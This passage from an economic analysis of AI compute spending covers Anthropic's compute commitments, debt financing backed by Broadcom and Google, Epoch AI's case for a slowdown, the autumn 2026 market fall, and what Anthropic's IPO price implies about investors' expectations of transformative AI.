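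Amodei also described the opposite danger to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, saying that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute to match expected revenue and that revenue came a year late. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 59% of its revenue on compute. Suppose it expects revenue to triple from $68 billion to $204 billion next year and commits 59% of that, or $120 billion, to compute. If the growth comes a year late, the compute bill exceeds revenue by $52 billion. Anthropic could survive that, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. If revenue reaches $204 billion and the company makes the same mistake by planning for it to triple again, the gap is about $157 billion, more than it now has.

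Meta can more easily afford to act on Zuckerberg's view because its advertising business would cover the losses if he is wrong. Anthropic has no such business. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments remain. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks Anthropic could struggle to pay if demand for its coding tools and other products is close to saturation.

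Buying too little compute has also cost money. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that investors preferred Anthropic's spending discipline to OpenAI's heavy buying, but also that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. By the third quarter, Anthropic had to rent extra compute on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals, and it blames its operating loss mainly on this.

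Long contracts lower the price but remove the option to stop, which was the only reason Pindyck's two-phase project was worth starting. A developer that signs a five- or ten-year lease has already committed to paying for much of the second phase, whatever it learns from the first.

Lenders have accepted some of this risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to fund a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. The chip maker Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar support to the data centres.

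$24 billion of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without that support pays 8.5% and is repaid last. If those lenders would lose everything in a default, the extra 2.75 percentage points compensate them for an additional default risk of about 2.5% a year. Lenders receive at most 8.5% even if Anthropic transforms the world economy, so they must be relying on ordinary revenue and not on h.

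Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The Information reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, and cites a projection that data centres could need nearly $7 trillion by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the large cloud companies was on course for $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected this spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow or use savings to keep expanding.

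### The case for a slowdown

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because investors don't know what more compute will return. A thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much, and the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. Investors would pay for one tenfold increase, see what the resulting product earned, and then decide on the next, rather than spend GATE's $25 trillion at once. A funder who follows the stopping rule would do the same. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

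Every tenfold increase also adds about a year between planning a model and selling it. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

Spending has accelerated since then. OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026 is about three times that of 2025, and Anthropic has signed contracts for far more than one step at a time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still doubling every nine months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI seems to have underestimated how quickly revenue would reassure investors. Its point about lead times is still harder to judge, because the longest delays come with new chip factories, which developers need only when they invest hundreds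 of billions of dollars.

### The market fall of autumn 2026

Investors became less confident in the autumn. Technology shares had their worst day in a year on 5 November, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* linked the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political opposition to data centres. A leading index of chip makers' shares fell by a quarter over October and November. By mid-November, Nvidia was in its worst run since 2008, according to Euronews' *Anthropic's record IPO lands as Nvidia suffers its worst run since 2008* (2026).

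Barmann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* that OpenAI had put off its stock market listing, probably until 2027. Anthropic went ahead with its listing on 19 November at $83 a share. The price passed $111 in early trading and then settled around $97, which valued the company at more than $1.3 trillion. Tangermann (2026) describes this in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* as far below the $2 trillion that people had originally expected.

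If V is $5 trillion and nothing else had changed, a difference of $700 billion would mean that investors had cut their estimate of Anthropic's total chance of success by 14 percentage points. But other things did change, and Tangermann also mentions the growing debt behind data centres, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive after a scandal, and the election of lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres. A higher discount rate can also have a large effect. If investors' required return exceeds the long-run growth of profits by four percentage points instead of three, a share loses a quarter of its value, as much as the chip index lost, even if expected profits stay the same.

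Chip makers' shares are an especially poor measure of h because they depend on how much developers spend, not on what they get for it. If investors thought more efficient algorithms would reduce demand for chips, Nvidia's shares would fall even as transformative AI came closer.

Anthropic's share price does give a rough upper limit on the chance investors see of a much larger prize. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares, so the ordinary business is worth at least zero to them, and the chance of the prize accounts for at most the full $1.3 trillion. With a V of $5 trillion, that chance is no more than 26% over all the company's future runs together, unless shareholders demand a large reward for bearing the risk. The chance investors have in mind is probably much lower, because the ordinary business must be worth a good deal, with revenue of $68 billion a year and still growing.
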